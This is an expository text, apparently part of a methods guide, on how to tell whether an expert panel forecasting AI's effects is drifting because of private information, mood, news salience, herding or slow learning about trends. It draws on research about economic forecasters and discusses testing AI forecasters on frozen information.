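In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) ran the error regression on both average and individual forecasts in 22 series covering output, prices, spending, unemployment and interest rates. The forecasts came from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which keeps its members anonymous, and Blue Chip, which names them. Each survey has about 40 forecasters at a time.

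β was positive for the average forecast in 17 of the 22 series, and significantly so in nine. It was negative for individual forecasts in 14 series, and significantly so in eight. The typical forecaster raised her forecast too much after good news, while the average forecast rose too little.

A panel average can underreact to news even when each forecaster overreacts, because each forecaster responds only to her own signal and not to the signals she can't see. In the model that Bordalo and colleagues use, forecasters exaggerate the effect of their latest news by a factor of 1 + θ, and the paper's estimates of θ average about 0.5. In the example with x at 1.2, an expert with θ at 0.5 would forecast 75% of her first signal instead of 50%. The panel average would be 0.9 instead of 0.6, which is still too low. Across many such questions, β after the first wave is +1/3 for the average and −1/3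 for individuals.

Overreaction makes this average more accurate, because it offsets part of the experts' caution. It can also hide the drift, because in the model experts exaggerate only the latest signal. In the second wave they drop their first exaggeration and add a new one, so the average stays at 0.9. A slope test on those two revisions would show nothing unusual for the average, but a slope of −1/3 for individuals.

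Answer noise is the main rival explanation, because an answer that is too high by chance raises the revision and lowers the eventual error. In the invented panel from earlier sections, noise alone would give an individual β of −0.19, and many of the individual coefficients are about that size. To deal with this, Bordalo and colleagues used revisions of the forecast for one quarter to predict errors in the forecast for another, and the coefficients stayed negative. That rules out independent slips, but not carelessness that affects a forecaster's whole questionnaire on a particular day.

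Incentives could also distort forecasts. A forecaster who wants to stand out may exaggerate, but the anonymous forecasters, who have little to gain from exaggerating, overreacted too. Wanting to stay close to the group would push the coefficient up, not down.

Fuhrer reached the opposite conclusion from the individual answers to the same US survey, along with a survey of US consumers and one of European forecasters. He found that respondents significantly underreact to new information. According to Clements, Fuhrer argues that a negative β isn't evidence of overreaction, because the level of the forecast predicts the error, not its revision. The dispute is unresolved, and Bordalo and colleagues themselves found individual underreaction in forecasts of unemployment and short-term interest rates. The gap between average and individual forecasts is more secure, since the average had a higher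 coefficient than individuals in all 22 series.

The gap should be smaller when more of the news is public. In the model, moving information from private to public signals while keeping the total fixed leaves the individual β unchanged and lowers the β of the average, possibly below zero. Bordalo and colleagues expect whole groups to overreact when a major innovation appears. In a later article, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer describe individual beliefs, and sometimes average beliefs, as too optimistic in good times and too pessimistic in bad times. AI experts get much of their news from the same public releases, so private information probably explains less of their panel's drift than it does in surveys of economists.

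### Reading the two results together

A researcher should run every test on both the individual answers and the panel average, and interpret the two results together. The table gives the four combinations, with examples from the series that Bordalo and colleagues studied. "Predictable" means that the coefficient differs significantly from zero.

| Average | Individuals | Example (β for average, β for individuals) | Likely explanation |
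|---|---|---|---|
| Not predictable | Not predictable | Five-year US Treasury rate (0.03, −0.11) | Efficient forecasts, or too little data to tell |
| Predictable | Not predictable | Residential investment (1.22, 0.01) | Private information, with no error by individuals |
| Not predictable | Predictable | AAA corporate bond rate (−0.01, −0.22) | Noise that cancels in the average, or overreaction that offsets the drift |
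| Predictable | Predictable | Unemployment (0.82, 0.34); nominal GDP (0.56, −0.22) | Same sign: individuals share the error. Opposite signs: they overreact to their own news and miss other people's |

When both coefficients are positive, the panel members may be reluctant to revise their forecasts, or they may all be learning about the same uncertain trend (covered in a later section). When both are negative, the members have probably overreacted to the same news. Forecasts of US federal spending are an example, with coefficients of −0.43 and −0.59, though the first is only marginally significant.

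Answer noise can produce the pattern in the second row even when experts absorb news slowly. The noise can mask a positive slope in individual answers but averages out across the panel, so the panel can look exactly like a rational one with private information. The researcher therefore needs to correct the individual slope for noise before concluding that the experts are efficient.

The individual test also needs many questions about different unknowns. On a single question, the mean of the individual revisions equals the revision of the panel average, so it drifts even if every expert is rational. The researcher should not remove this drift by subtracting the panel average from each answer. In the private-signals example, an expert whose first forecast is one point above the average will, on average, revise a third of a point less than the panel in the next wave. After the subtraction, she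 appears to be overreacting or herding toward the panel average, even though she has never seen it.

Pooling different people can cause an error in the other direction. Bordalo and colleagues point out that a habitual optimist tends to receive bad news, revise downward and still end up too high. Her revisions and errors are both negative, which looks like underreaction. The researchers therefore also ran a separate regression for each forecaster, and the median coefficients mostly remained negative, which indicates overreaction. AI panels have too few waves for separate regressions, but a researcher can check whether leaving out the most optimistic and most pessimistic members changes the slope.

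### What showing the group's answer should do

In theory, drift caused by private information should end soon after panelists see the average. If the experts in the example learn that the first-wave average is 0.6, and know that each of them halved her signal, they can double the average to get x = 1.2. The average then jumps from 0.6 to 1.2 in the second wave and stays there.

A panel could also stop drifting for a bad reason. If the experts adopt 0.6 because everyone else seems to believe it, the drift ends with the whole panel agreeing on half the correct answer. The answers converge whether the reason is good or bad, but the average moves further in the direction it was already going only when the reason is good, so a researcher should look at the average as well as the spread. The next section covers experiments that show the group's answer to some panelists and hide it from others.

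Real panelists can't double the average, because they don't know how cautious the others have been or how much their information overlaps. Bordalo and colleagues show that seeing earlier averages makes little difference if the quantity being forecast keeps changing, because those averages reveal only its past values. The growth forecasters that Dovern and colleagues studied could probably see each other's forecasts from the month before, and their averages still drifted. So if a panel's average keeps drifting after the organisers publish its results, that is some evidence against private information as the cause, but it doesn't rule out that explanation.

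Reporting the median instead of the mean doesn't remove the drift. In the example, the experts' forecasts in each wave are spread symmetrically around the panel average, so the median also moves from x/2 to 2x/3 to 3x/4. Using the median limits the effect of extreme answers, but here the typical expert's forecast is cautious too.

Probabilities behave similarly. Suppose the same experts start with a 50% probability that x is above zero. If x is 1.2, their median probability rises to 80%, 92% and then 96% over three waves, while the mean rises to 76%, 86% and then 91%. The mean is lower because experts with misleading signals pull it down.

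## Separating new evidence from mood, news salience and herding

Private information, mood, news salience and herding can all make a panel's average forecast drift, and the slope and movement tests don't distinguish between these causes. To separate them, a researcher needs extra questions, exact answer times or a randomised comparison, and usually has to arrange these before the wave begins.

### Placebo questions for mood

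A change of mood moves answers to many questions at once. Suppose the panel's average revision on question j is

rⱼ = wⱼ·m + nⱼ

where m is the change in mood between two waves, wⱼ is how strongly mood affects answers to that question, and nⱼ is the panel's response to new evidence about its subject. The researcher sees only rⱼ. If he adds a question for which nⱼ should be about zero, any revision on that question measures mood.

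A question can serve as a placebo, like the dummy pill in a drug trial, if the release of a new AI model gives panelists almost no evidence about the answer. Examples are the number of people who will die in earthquakes in the 2030s and the population of Japan in 2040.

LEAP already asks two questions that could serve this purpose. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that LEAP's ninth wave asked for the chance of a catastrophe from any source that kills more than 10% of the world's population, and the chance of one on that scale directly caused by AI. The difference between the two answers is roughly the chance of a catastrophe with some other cause. Suppose that over a year the average answer rises from 6% to 9% for any source and from 2% to 3% for AI. The chance from other causes has then risen from 4% to 6%. Both parts have grown by half, which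 looks like general gloom. If the answer for any source had risen only to 7%, the chance from other causes would have stayed at 4%, and the whole revision would concern AI. The comparison is imperfect because AI might also make a war or a pandemic more likely without directly causing it.

A placebo question about earthquakes detects general gloom, but it may miss enthusiasm or fear about AI alone. To detect those, the researcher can ask about AI in a period that has already ended, such as the share of work hours that AI assisted in November 2024. A model released in 2026 cannot have changed that share. If panelists raise their estimates after a year of exciting releases, and nobody has published new data on 2024, the excitement has probably affected their answers.

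Comparing forecasts of good and bad effects can also help separate evidence from mood. Strong evidence that AI is becoming more capable should raise forecasts of some benefits and some harms together, whereas a more optimistic mood should raise forecasts of benefits and lower forecasts of harms. LEAP's experts don't seem to answer such questions from general optimism or pessimism alone. In the eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute found that 72.7% of them expected AI to make people better at solving problems over the next 20 years, while 68.4% expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. Because these answers come from one wave, they don't show whether a change of mood would shift both forecasts.

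Suppose answers to the AI questions rise by an average of 0.4 times the typical answer noise, and answers to the placebo questions by 0.1 times. Mood then accounts for a quarter of the rise on the AI questions if it affects all the questions equally, and for more if the mood is mainly about AI. The placebo result is therefore closer to a minimum for mood's effect on the AI questions than to an estimate of it.

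A constant bias is less of a problem than a changing one. Bright Line Watch surveys political scientists about American democracy, and its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives some expert forecasts both as medians and with a correction for the experts' pessimism. If a panel is always equally pessimistic, the pessimism cancels out when one forecast is subtracted from the next, so the placebo questions only have to detect changes in pessimism.

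The method depends on choosing good placebo questions. AI could plausibly affect electricity prices, economic growth and even population forecasts, so a revision on those questions may reflect real learning. But a question so remote that panelists always repeat their old answer will not pick up changes in mood. The researcher should therefore use several placebos and choose them before seeing any revisions. *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys* (Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe, 2026) also advises checking whether the weather differed enough between waves to affect respondents' moods.

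### A jump inside one survey window

News salience should make answers jump when coverage is heavy and fall back when it fades. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a similar experience. In January its writer predicted that AI systems would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. A few months later, amid a flurry of news about AI proving dozens of obscure theorems, she decided the prediction had clearly failed. When she checked, the case was more ambiguous than she had assumed.

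If something newsworthy happens while a survey is open, the researcher can compare the answers from before and after it. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández reviewed more than 40 such studies in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, many of them about terrorist attacks or political scandals. The comparison is valid only if the event is the only thing that makes later answers differ from earlier ones, and the date on which people answer is unrelated to what they would have said without the event.

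An event of this kind occurred while LEAP's eighth wave was open, from April 20 to May 11, 2026. On May 8, METR published a result that more than doubled the record time horizon at an 80% success rate, to 3.1 hours. The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows no other addition during the wave.

It helps to decide in advance how an informed panelist should respond to the news. If her forecast of the record at the end of 2026 was below 3.1 hours, she should certainly raise it, because the record had already passed that forecast. The proportion of late answers below 3.1 hours therefore shows roughly how many late respondents had missed the news or were careless. Her rating of AI's impact in 2040 should hardly change, because one benchmark result is weak evidence about society 14 years later. Much higher late answers than early ones to the 2040 question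 would suggest salience, or overreaction to weak evidence.

### Why three days of answers prove little

Only three full days remained after May 8. If answers had arrived evenly over the 22 days, about 36 of the 264 matched experts and superforecasters would have answered in those three days, and about 216 before May 8. With groups of this size, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least

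2.80 × √(1/36 + 1/216) = 0.50

standard deviations. Between the first and eighth waves, 74% of participants changed their rating of AI's impact by no more than one level. If revisions follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.9 levels, so the late group would have to have revised by about 0.45 levels more than the early group. That is more than twice the experts' average rise over nine months.

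Late respondents may also differ from early ones, since they may be busier or have waited on purpose. Muñoz and colleagues point out that respondents to an online survey can postpone answering until an expected event has happened. The three days were also a Saturday, a Sunday and the Monday on which the survey closed, while the earlier answers came mostly on weekdays. Bertoli and colleagues recommend surveying both groups on the same days of the week.

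Some panelists may have known the result in advance. METR says a measurement usually takes at least one to two weeks, and publication can come much later. LEAP's experts include people who work in the AI industry, and any who had heard about the model would have answered the early survey with the news already in mind. That would make the difference between early and late answers too small.

The event also involved more than one piece of news. In the same update, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An expert who raised her forecast that weekend may have been reacting to the new record, to the suggestion that the tests were becoming too easy, or to how journalists and colleagues interpreted both. She may also have been thinking of another model, since METR's page lists three recent ones, including GPT-5.5, that it had not yet measured.

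Ordinary significance tests can also mistake other changes in a survey for the effect of an event. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* reports more than 45 million placebo tests on surveys from 40 countries between 2002 and 2024. The tests produced false positives at more than twice the intended 5% rate, mainly because the mix of respondents changed while a survey was open and because opinions were already drifting.

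LEAP can run its own placebo test by comparing the last three days with the rest of the window in each of the seven earlier waves, when no such event occurred. Even if the event had no effect, its wave would have the largest jump of the eight one time in eight. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 12.5%, which is too high to rule out chance.

Unlike an ordinary opinion survey, the panel records what each respondent said in earlier waves. Researchers can therefore compare how early and late respondents revised their answers, which removes lasting differences between the two groups. *The Longitudinal Unexpected Event during Survey Design* (Bargsted, 2025) examines how to combine the before-and-after comparison with panel data in this way. Comparing revisions doesn't help if late respondents were already changing their minds faster than the others.

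A better approach is to invite a random half of the panel in the first ten days and the other half in the last ten. Any event near the middle would then divide the panel into two comparable groups of about 132. The smallest difference the study could reliably detect would fall from 0.50 to 0.34 standard deviations. That is still about 0.3 levels on the impact scale, so a single event would rarely give a clear answer.

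A clear jump would not show that salience caused it either, because a new record is both news and evidence. The researcher can test salience separately by showing a random half of the panel a neutral list of the past year's AI results just before they answer, and asking which results they already knew about. If a panelist knew all of them, the list gave her no new information, so any difference between her forecasts and those of similar panelists who saw no list comes from being reminded of the results.

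### Measuring how much of a jump survives

The other way to tell evidence from salience is to wait. By the martingale property, the expected later forecast of a panel that learned something from an event equals its forecast just after the event. Whatever came from attention alone should disappear. The share that survives is

k = (later average − average before) / (average after − average before)

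Suppose a panel's average is 30% before an event, 40% just after it and 33% three waves later. Three of the ten points remain, so k is 3/10. If the panel had responded only to evidence, k would be 1 on average. A value above 1 means that the panel was slow to respond to the news.

One event is not enough to estimate k. If unrelated news typically moves the average by five points over the same three waves, then k for a jump of ten points is uncertain by about 0.5. Averaging over 25 similar and independent events would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.1. LEAP runs a survey every month but doesn't repeat the same questions each time, so collecting 25 such events would take years. Short, frequent surveys that repeat a few questions would make this much quicker.

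The researcher should choose events from a source that doesn't depend on the panel, such as METR's update log or the number of news articles, rather than by looking for jumps in the answers. Some jumps are chance errors, which would disappear in the next wave and look like fading salience. Muñoz and colleagues suggest checking online search trends and newspapers for other events, and the same records show when coverage of the chosen event faded. If answers fall back only when coverage does, salience is the likely cause. If they fall back while the event is still in the headlines, the panel probably overreacted at first and then corrected itself.

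### Herding to protect a reputation

People can follow a group because it knows something they don't, or because it is risky to be wrong alone. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their reputation may copy other managers' investments and ignore what they know themselves. This can be rational for each manager, even though society loses the information they ignore.

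Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) restate the model step by step in a comment with the same title. To apply it to experts instead of managers, suppose experts say in turn whether AI will noticeably raise productivity growth by 2040. Half of them are good forecasters, whose private evidence points to the right answer 80% of the time. The other half have private evidence that is right only 50% of the time. Nobody knows who the good forecasters are, including the experts themselves. The evidence of an expert chosen at random is then right 65% of the time.

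After the outcome is known, employers update their estimate of the chance that each expert is a good forecaster. It rises from 50% to 62% (0.40/0.65) if her answer was right and falls to 29% (0.10/0.35) if it was wrong. An expert who cares only about her reputation therefore gives whichever answer is more likely to be right.

Suppose "yes" and "no" start out equally likely. The first expert's evidence points to yes, so she says yes. The second expert's evidence points to no, which cancels what she learned from the first answer and puts her back at 50%. Both answers are then equally good for her reputation. Scharfstein and Stein added the assumption that good forecasters tend to make the same errors. Disagreement then makes it more likely that at least one of the two experts is a poor forecaster, so the second is safer copying the first.

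Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that herding doesn't need this assumption. The tie occurs only because the starting chance was exactly 50%. If it was 55%, the first expert said yes and the second expert's evidence points to no, the two cancel and leave her at 55%. If employers believed that her answer reflected her evidence, saying yes would give her an expected reputation of 0.55 × 62% + 0.45 × 29% = 47%, and saying no would give her 43%. She therefore says yes whatever her evidence shows. Employers realise this, so neither they nor the third expert learn anything from her answer. He is in the same position as she was and also says yes, as do the experts after him, so a hundred experts could agree on the strength of one person's evidence.

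Even people who only want to be right can end up copying each other, which Ottaviani and Sørensen call statistical herding. It happens when earlier decisions provide so much evidence that no single person's information could outweigh it. Asking for probabilities reduces the problem, because a panelist who says 55% reveals more than one who says yes. But an expert who believes the probability is 20% might still say 35% if she knows that the panel's median is 50%.

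### Testing for herding when outcomes are known

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) devised a test for herding that compares forecasts with outcomes. *Do German security analysts herd?* (Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues, 2009) explains that an honest forecast is as likely to be too high as too low, wherever it lies relative to the consensus (the average of earlier published forecasts). If an analyst privately expects earnings of 10 but publishes 8 to stay closer to a consensus of 6, earnings will exceed her forecast more than half the time.

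The test statistic S is the average of the share of forecasts above the consensus that turned out too high and the share of forecasts below the consensus that turned out too low. Honest forecasters have an S of 0.5. If 40% of the forecasts above the consensus were too high and 42% of those below it were too low, S would be 0.41, which indicates herding. An S above 0.5 indicates anti-herding, in which forecasters exaggerate their difference from the group.

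Shared surprises don't distort S much. If profits rise unexpectedly everywhere, perhaps 30% of honest forecasts above the consensus will be too high and 70% of those below it will be too low, but S, the average of the two shares, is still 0.5. But Naujoks and colleagues warn that forecasters who start from the last known result and adjust slowly can look like herders even if they ignore one another.

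Analysts often anti-herd, meaning they exaggerate their differences from the consensus. About 60% of the forecasts by German analysts between 1994 and 2005 overshot in the direction away from the consensus, even for technology companies during the bubble around 2000. But Rülke, Silgoner and Wörz (2012), in *Herding Behavior of Business Cycle Forecasters in Times of Economic Crises*, found that economic forecasters, who anti-herd in most industrial countries, tend to herd when uncertainty is high. Forecasts of AI's effects in 2040 are highly uncertain, so AI panelists may herd too.

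S does not work for forecasts of the probability of a yes-or-no event. A forecast of 60% is always too low if the event happens and too high if it doesn't, so an honest forecaster's errors don't split evenly between too low and too high. The researcher can instead regress the outcome minus the forecast on the forecast minus the earlier consensus. If panelists are honest, the slope is zero. A positive slope means the outcomes lay further from the consensus than the forecasts did, which indicates herding.

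Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, applied this regression to nine currencies over about 30 years. They found neither herding nor anti-herding in 51% of cases, anti-herding in 31% and herding in 18%. A test that needs no outcomes, which checks whether forecasters above the consensus later revise downward, suggested herding in 86% of cases. That figure dropped to 44% when the test used an older consensus, which forecasters could certainly have seen. Answer noise can also make forecasters above the consensus later revise downward, just as it lowers the Martingale Score. Allayioti and Garratt concluded that the differences between forecasters came mostly from differing views and noise.

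Only the weaker kind of test is available for AI panels' forecasts about 2040. A panel can still calculate S on quantities with near deadlines, such as METR's record at the end of 2026, and use it as a rough guide to how its members behave. *Do financial analysts herd?* offers a test that needs no outcomes. The test checks whether forecasts become less spread out as the number of forecasters grows, and the paper found strong evidence that analysts have an incentive to herd. An AI panel would need groups of different sizes to use this test.

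### Showing the median to half the panel

For unresolved questions, the most reliable test for herding is to show the panel's last median to a random half of the members and hide it from the others. Both halves see the same news between waves, so its effect cancels out when they are compared. This test becomes more precise as the panel adds members, unlike the test for slow absorption of shared news.

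Suppose the last median was 40%. Among members who answered 20% last time, those who see the median now answer 27% on average, and those who don't see it answer 22%. The two-point rise in the second group comes from news and noise. Seeing the median accounts for the other five points, a quarter of the 20-point gap between the members' earlier answer and the median.

To tell whether members learned from the median or merely conformed to it, the researcher can look at what happens to the average and the spread:

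| The half that saw the median, compared with the half that didn't | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Average moves further in the direction of earlier drift, and answers are closer together | Members combined their private information |
| Average is the same, and answers are closer together | Conformity, or members had little private information to combine |
| Average and spread are both the same | Members ignored the median or already knew it |
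| Answers are further apart | Anti-herding |

To separate conformity from learning in the second row, the organisers can show some members the median of five randomly chosen colleagues and others the median of fifty, and tell each group how many answers its median is based on. This involves no deception, because every median is real. Members who are weighing evidence should move further toward the median of fifty. If both groups move equally far toward their medians, they are probably conforming, although some people may underestimate how much more informative fifty answers are than five.

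The organisers can also test the reputational explanation by telling a random half of the panel that their answers will be published by name. If named members stay closer to the median than anonymous ones, they are probably protecting their reputations. Some experts may refuse to be named, which would make the two halves less comparable.

The median must stay secret until the wave closes. LEAP publishes its results, so members who aren't shown a median could look it up, and the experiment would then underestimate the effect of seeing the median. New questions avoid this problem because nobody has seen a median for them yet.

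Researchers have studied this kind of feedback since the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In a Delphi survey, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and answer again, often several times. The answers almost always move closer together, but researchers disagree about whether they become more accurate. Woudenberg's review *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991) found no evidence that the method was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgments, and concluded that agreement came mainly from pressure to conform. Rowe and Wright's *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two.

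*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which 144 students answered factual questions, such as statistics about crime and geography, and some could see other people's answers between rounds. Those students' answers moved closer together, but the group's average did not become more accurate. If a panel's forecasts converge after it publishes a median, the narrower spread is therefore not enough to show that the forecasts have improved, because members may just have moved toward the median.

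### What written reasons add

Panelists can explain why they changed their answers, which the numbers alone don't show. LEAP asks for written reasons, and Murphy and colleagues collected 1.7 million words of them. For each large revision, the researcher can check whether the reason names a specific piece of evidence, whether that evidence appeared after the previous wave, and whether it bears on the question. Two people should judge the reasons independently without seeing the forecasts, because it is easy to find a good reason for a revision you already think is sensible.

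If most panelists cite new, relevant evidence when they revise their forecasts, the revisions are more likely to reflect learning. If they mostly write that "things are moving fast" or repeat an argument from the previous wave, mood or news salience is a more likely cause. Many panelists naming the same article suggests that they are reacting to shared news, and phrases such as "most experts think" suggest that the group influenced them.

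The reasons forecasters give are weaker evidence than they seem, because people can easily invent a justification after changing their minds for some other reason. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that forecasters who agreed on the direction of AI's effects gave very different explanations. Some attributed high company valuations and the building of data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring companies far more revenue without more staff. Such varied reasons could mean that forecasters have different private information, or that they share a mood and each explain it in their own way.

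Asking for reasons in advance is more informative than asking for them afterward. In each wave, panelists could name one result that would change their forecasts and say by how much. Suppose a panelist who gives an event a 30% chance writes that she would raise her forecast to 35% if METR reported an 80% time horizon of three hours by June. METR then publishes that result, and she raises her forecast to 45%. Five of the 15 points match the change she said the result would cause. The other ten came from other news, a change in how she judges the same evidence, or salience. Her new written reason may help show which.

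### Rerunning an AI forecaster on frozen information

According to an article in the Hindustan Times, developers can wipe an AI forecaster's memory, give it a snapshot of past data and run it again on the same question as often as they like. A researcher can therefore make a comparison that is impossible with people, by running the system repeatedly on everything published before April 20, 2026, and then on everything published before May 11. The change in its average answer estimates how much the news published between those dates justified changing the forecast.

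A system's answers also contain noise, but averaging repeated runs reduces it. If one answer typically varies by four points, the average of 20 runs is uncertain by 0.9 points, and the difference between two such averages by about 1.3. With 80 runs per average, the uncertainty in the difference falls to 0.6 points.

He can then change the information to see what moved the forecast. If removing METR's result from the May file returns the forecast to its April value, that result explains the change. To test salience, he can replace two hundred articles about a model release with a single neutral summary. If the system's forecast then rises less, the amount of coverage was affecting it, and may have affected the panelists too.

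The comparison is useful only if the systems forecast well. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a four-month forecasting tournament.

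The evidence of parity has weaknesses. The superforecasters' predictions on ForecastBench date from 2024, and the institute bridges the gap with a statistical adjustment that it says grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the same objection more strongly, though the company has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench, human or AI, had demonstrably beaten the market price supplied with each question. A system that relies on such prices is partly repeating the crowd's opinion. An independent check on herding therefore requires removing prediction markets, expert surveys and reports about either from the files.

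A system whose files stop at April 20 may still know what happened afterward if it was trained on later text. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) calls tests on questions with known answers error-prone, partly because of such leaks. Examining LEAP's revisions since the first wave in the summer of 2025 would require a system whose training ended before then, which would be older and probably a weaker forecaster than those that reached parity in 2026.

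Forecasts being compared should have matching dates, but in published comparisons they often don't. Bright Line Watch shows expert forecasts beside those of three AI systems, but one system made its forecasts on June 16, while the experts had until July 27. In those 41 days the experts could have learned things that the system could not have used.

Questions about AI itself are the hardest case. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that both superforecasters and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. It cites, for example, their summer 2026 forecast of only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. If a panel raises its forecasts while an AI system barely changes its own, the panel may have followed the mood, or the system may again have been too slow to update. No one has yet tested AI forecasters rigorously over several years, and the earlier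 experiments showed that language models make their own errors when they update.

One failure of AI forecasters resembles the mood that placebo questions are meant to detect. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told the blog's author that an AI forecaster instructed to adopt the view that AI will advance very fast gives higher answers to every question about AI, without working out what that view implies for each one. The researcher should therefore give the AI forecaster the placebo questions too, and compare its answers with the panel's.

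## Why a real slow trend can make revisions predictable

Experts can fail the slope test without any change of mood, herding or carelessness if they are still learning how the thing they forecast behaves in the long run. The martingale proof shows that a forecaster's next revision averages zero given what she knows. Testing this on recorded revisions requires assuming that the forecaster also knows the process that produces the outcomes. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2024) drop that assumption in *Learning about the Long Run*. In their model, rational forecasters who don't know a series' long-run behaviour make biased forecasts, repeat their errors and revise predictably, sometimes for decades.

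### A slow part and a temporary part

The working-paper version, by Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), sets the model out in detail for short-term interest rates. Each quarter a forecaster sees the rate y, which she takes to be the sum of two parts that she can't observe separately:

yₜ = μₜ + xₜ

The slow part, μ, takes a random step every quarter and has no tendency to return to its earlier level. The temporary part, x, fades, keeping on average a share ρ of its value from one quarter to the next. The parameter γ is the slow part's share of the variance of each quarter's shocks. Changes in the rate are all temporary if γ is zero and all permanent if γ is one.

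Her forecast for h quarters ahead is μₜ + ρʰxₜ. Suppose ρ is 0.76 and the rate unexpectedly rises by one point. If the whole rise is temporary, she should raise her forecast for a year ahead by 0.76⁴, or 0.33 points. If the whole rise is in the slow part, she should raise it by a full point. She can't tell how much of the rise is temporary, so she divides it according to what she believes about γ and ρ. If she underestimates how much the slow part moves, she raises her forecast too little, the next figures come in higher than she expected, and she raises it again.

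She uses these surprises to improve her beliefs about γ and ρ too, but this takes a very long time because quarterly ups and downs contain little information about the long run. A rise that lasts longer than expected is also ambiguous, since temporary changes may fade slowly or the slow part may move a lot.

### Learning a tenth at a time

A simpler version shows the effect on revisions. Suppose temporary swings vanish within one wave, and a panelist correctly believes that the steps of the slow part are typically about a tenth as large as those swings. Her best rule is to close a tenth of the gap between her current estimate and each new reading. (The best weight w satisfies w²/(1 − w) = the variance of the steps divided by the variance of the swings. With w at 0.1 this ratio is 0.011, and its square root is about 0.1.)

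Then the slow part shifts up by 1 and stays there. Leaving out the swings, which average zero, her forecasts go as follows:

| Wave | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.081 | 0.073 | 0.066 |
| Forecast | 0.100 | 0.190 | 0.271 | 0.344 | 0.410 |

Each revision is 0.9 times the one before, so the slope is 0.9. She needs seven waves to get halfway and 22 to get 90% of the way. After each revision, the remaining gap is nine times as large as the revision, so the regression of errors on revisions described in the section on panel averages would give a β of 9.

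The cautious panelist would do worse if she moved faster. If she adopted each new reading in full, she would reach the new level in one wave, but she would also follow every temporary swing. Even with her caution, swings of about five points move her forecast by about half a point per wave, which is five times her first step toward the new level. Her run of revisions toward that level is real, but a researcher would have trouble seeing it in a handful of waves.

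### One history out of many

These predictable revisions are consistent with the proof that the expected revision is zero. The proof averages over all the histories that the forecaster thinks possible, but a researcher sees only the one that happened.

Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 10% chance that productivity growth has moved permanently to a higher level. If it has, each year's figure has a 70% chance of being high, and if it hasn't, a 30% chance. The table shows her average probability of a lasting shift, calculated with Bayes' rule, after each year's figure.

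| | Start | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histories with a lasting shift (10 in 100) | 10% | 15.8% | 22.8% | 30.0% |
| Histories without one (90 in 100) | 10% | 9.4% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| All histories | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Over all 100 histories, her revisions average zero in every wave. But if the shift has happened, she will on average revise upward year after year, and a researcher will find drift in her forecasts. She can't correct for it because she doesn't know whether the shift has happened.

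Across forecasts of 100 unrelated trends, the ten large rises and 90 small falls would cancel out. But 30 questions about one technology provide something much closer to a single history than to 30 separate ones, however many experts answer them.

The forecasters in Farmer and colleagues' model are in the same position. At every date they expect their future forecasts to show no patterns, and the patterns appear only in hindsight. Studying old revisions would not necessarily help them. Farmer and colleagues cite Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma (2022), who found that adding past revisions to a forecasting model made its new forecasts worse, even though those revisions fail the standard tests.

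### Forecasts of interest rates

To see whether this could explain real forecasts, Farmer and colleagues took the average forecast of the three-month US Treasury bill rate from the Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1981 and 2019. The forecasters overestimated the rate by an average of 0.18 percentage points one quarter ahead and 0.70 points four quarters ahead, and their errors tended to repeat. When they revised a forecast by one point, the rate ended up further in the same direction than the new forecast, by an average of 0.23 points one quarter ahead and 0.62 points three quarters ahead, so later revisions tended to continue the earlier one.

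Private information is an unlikely explanation, because every professional can look up the Treasury bill rate. Individual forecasters also underreacted, though less than the average did. Their coefficients at one, two and three quarters were 0.05, 0.18 and 0.29, compared with 0.23, 0.34 and 0.62 for the average. If everyone is learning about the same uncertain trend, both sets of coefficients should be positive.

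Farmer and colleagues then simulated rational forecasters who started learning in 1951, when an agreement with the US Treasury freed the Federal Reserve from holding interest rates down. The simulated forecasters began with the belief that about 9% of the variance of quarterly shocks was lasting. From then on they saw only the actual rates and updated by Bayes' rule. The match with the real survey was close:

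| | Real forecasters | Simulated forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, one quarter ahead | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Average error, four quarters ahead | −0.70 | −0.51 |
| Error per point of revision, one quarter ahead | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Error per point of revision, three quarters ahead | 0.62 | 0.89 |

This match is partly built in, because Farmer and colleagues searched for the starting beliefs that came closest to reproducing the anomalies. A sceptic could object that suitable beliefs can explain almost any failed test. Farmer and colleagues respond that the beliefs they found were vague and fitted the experience of the time. The yield on British government bonds, for example, never rose above 6% between 1727 and 1951, through the Napoleonic Wars and two world wars. That record gave forecasters no reason to expect the climb of the 1960s and 1970s.

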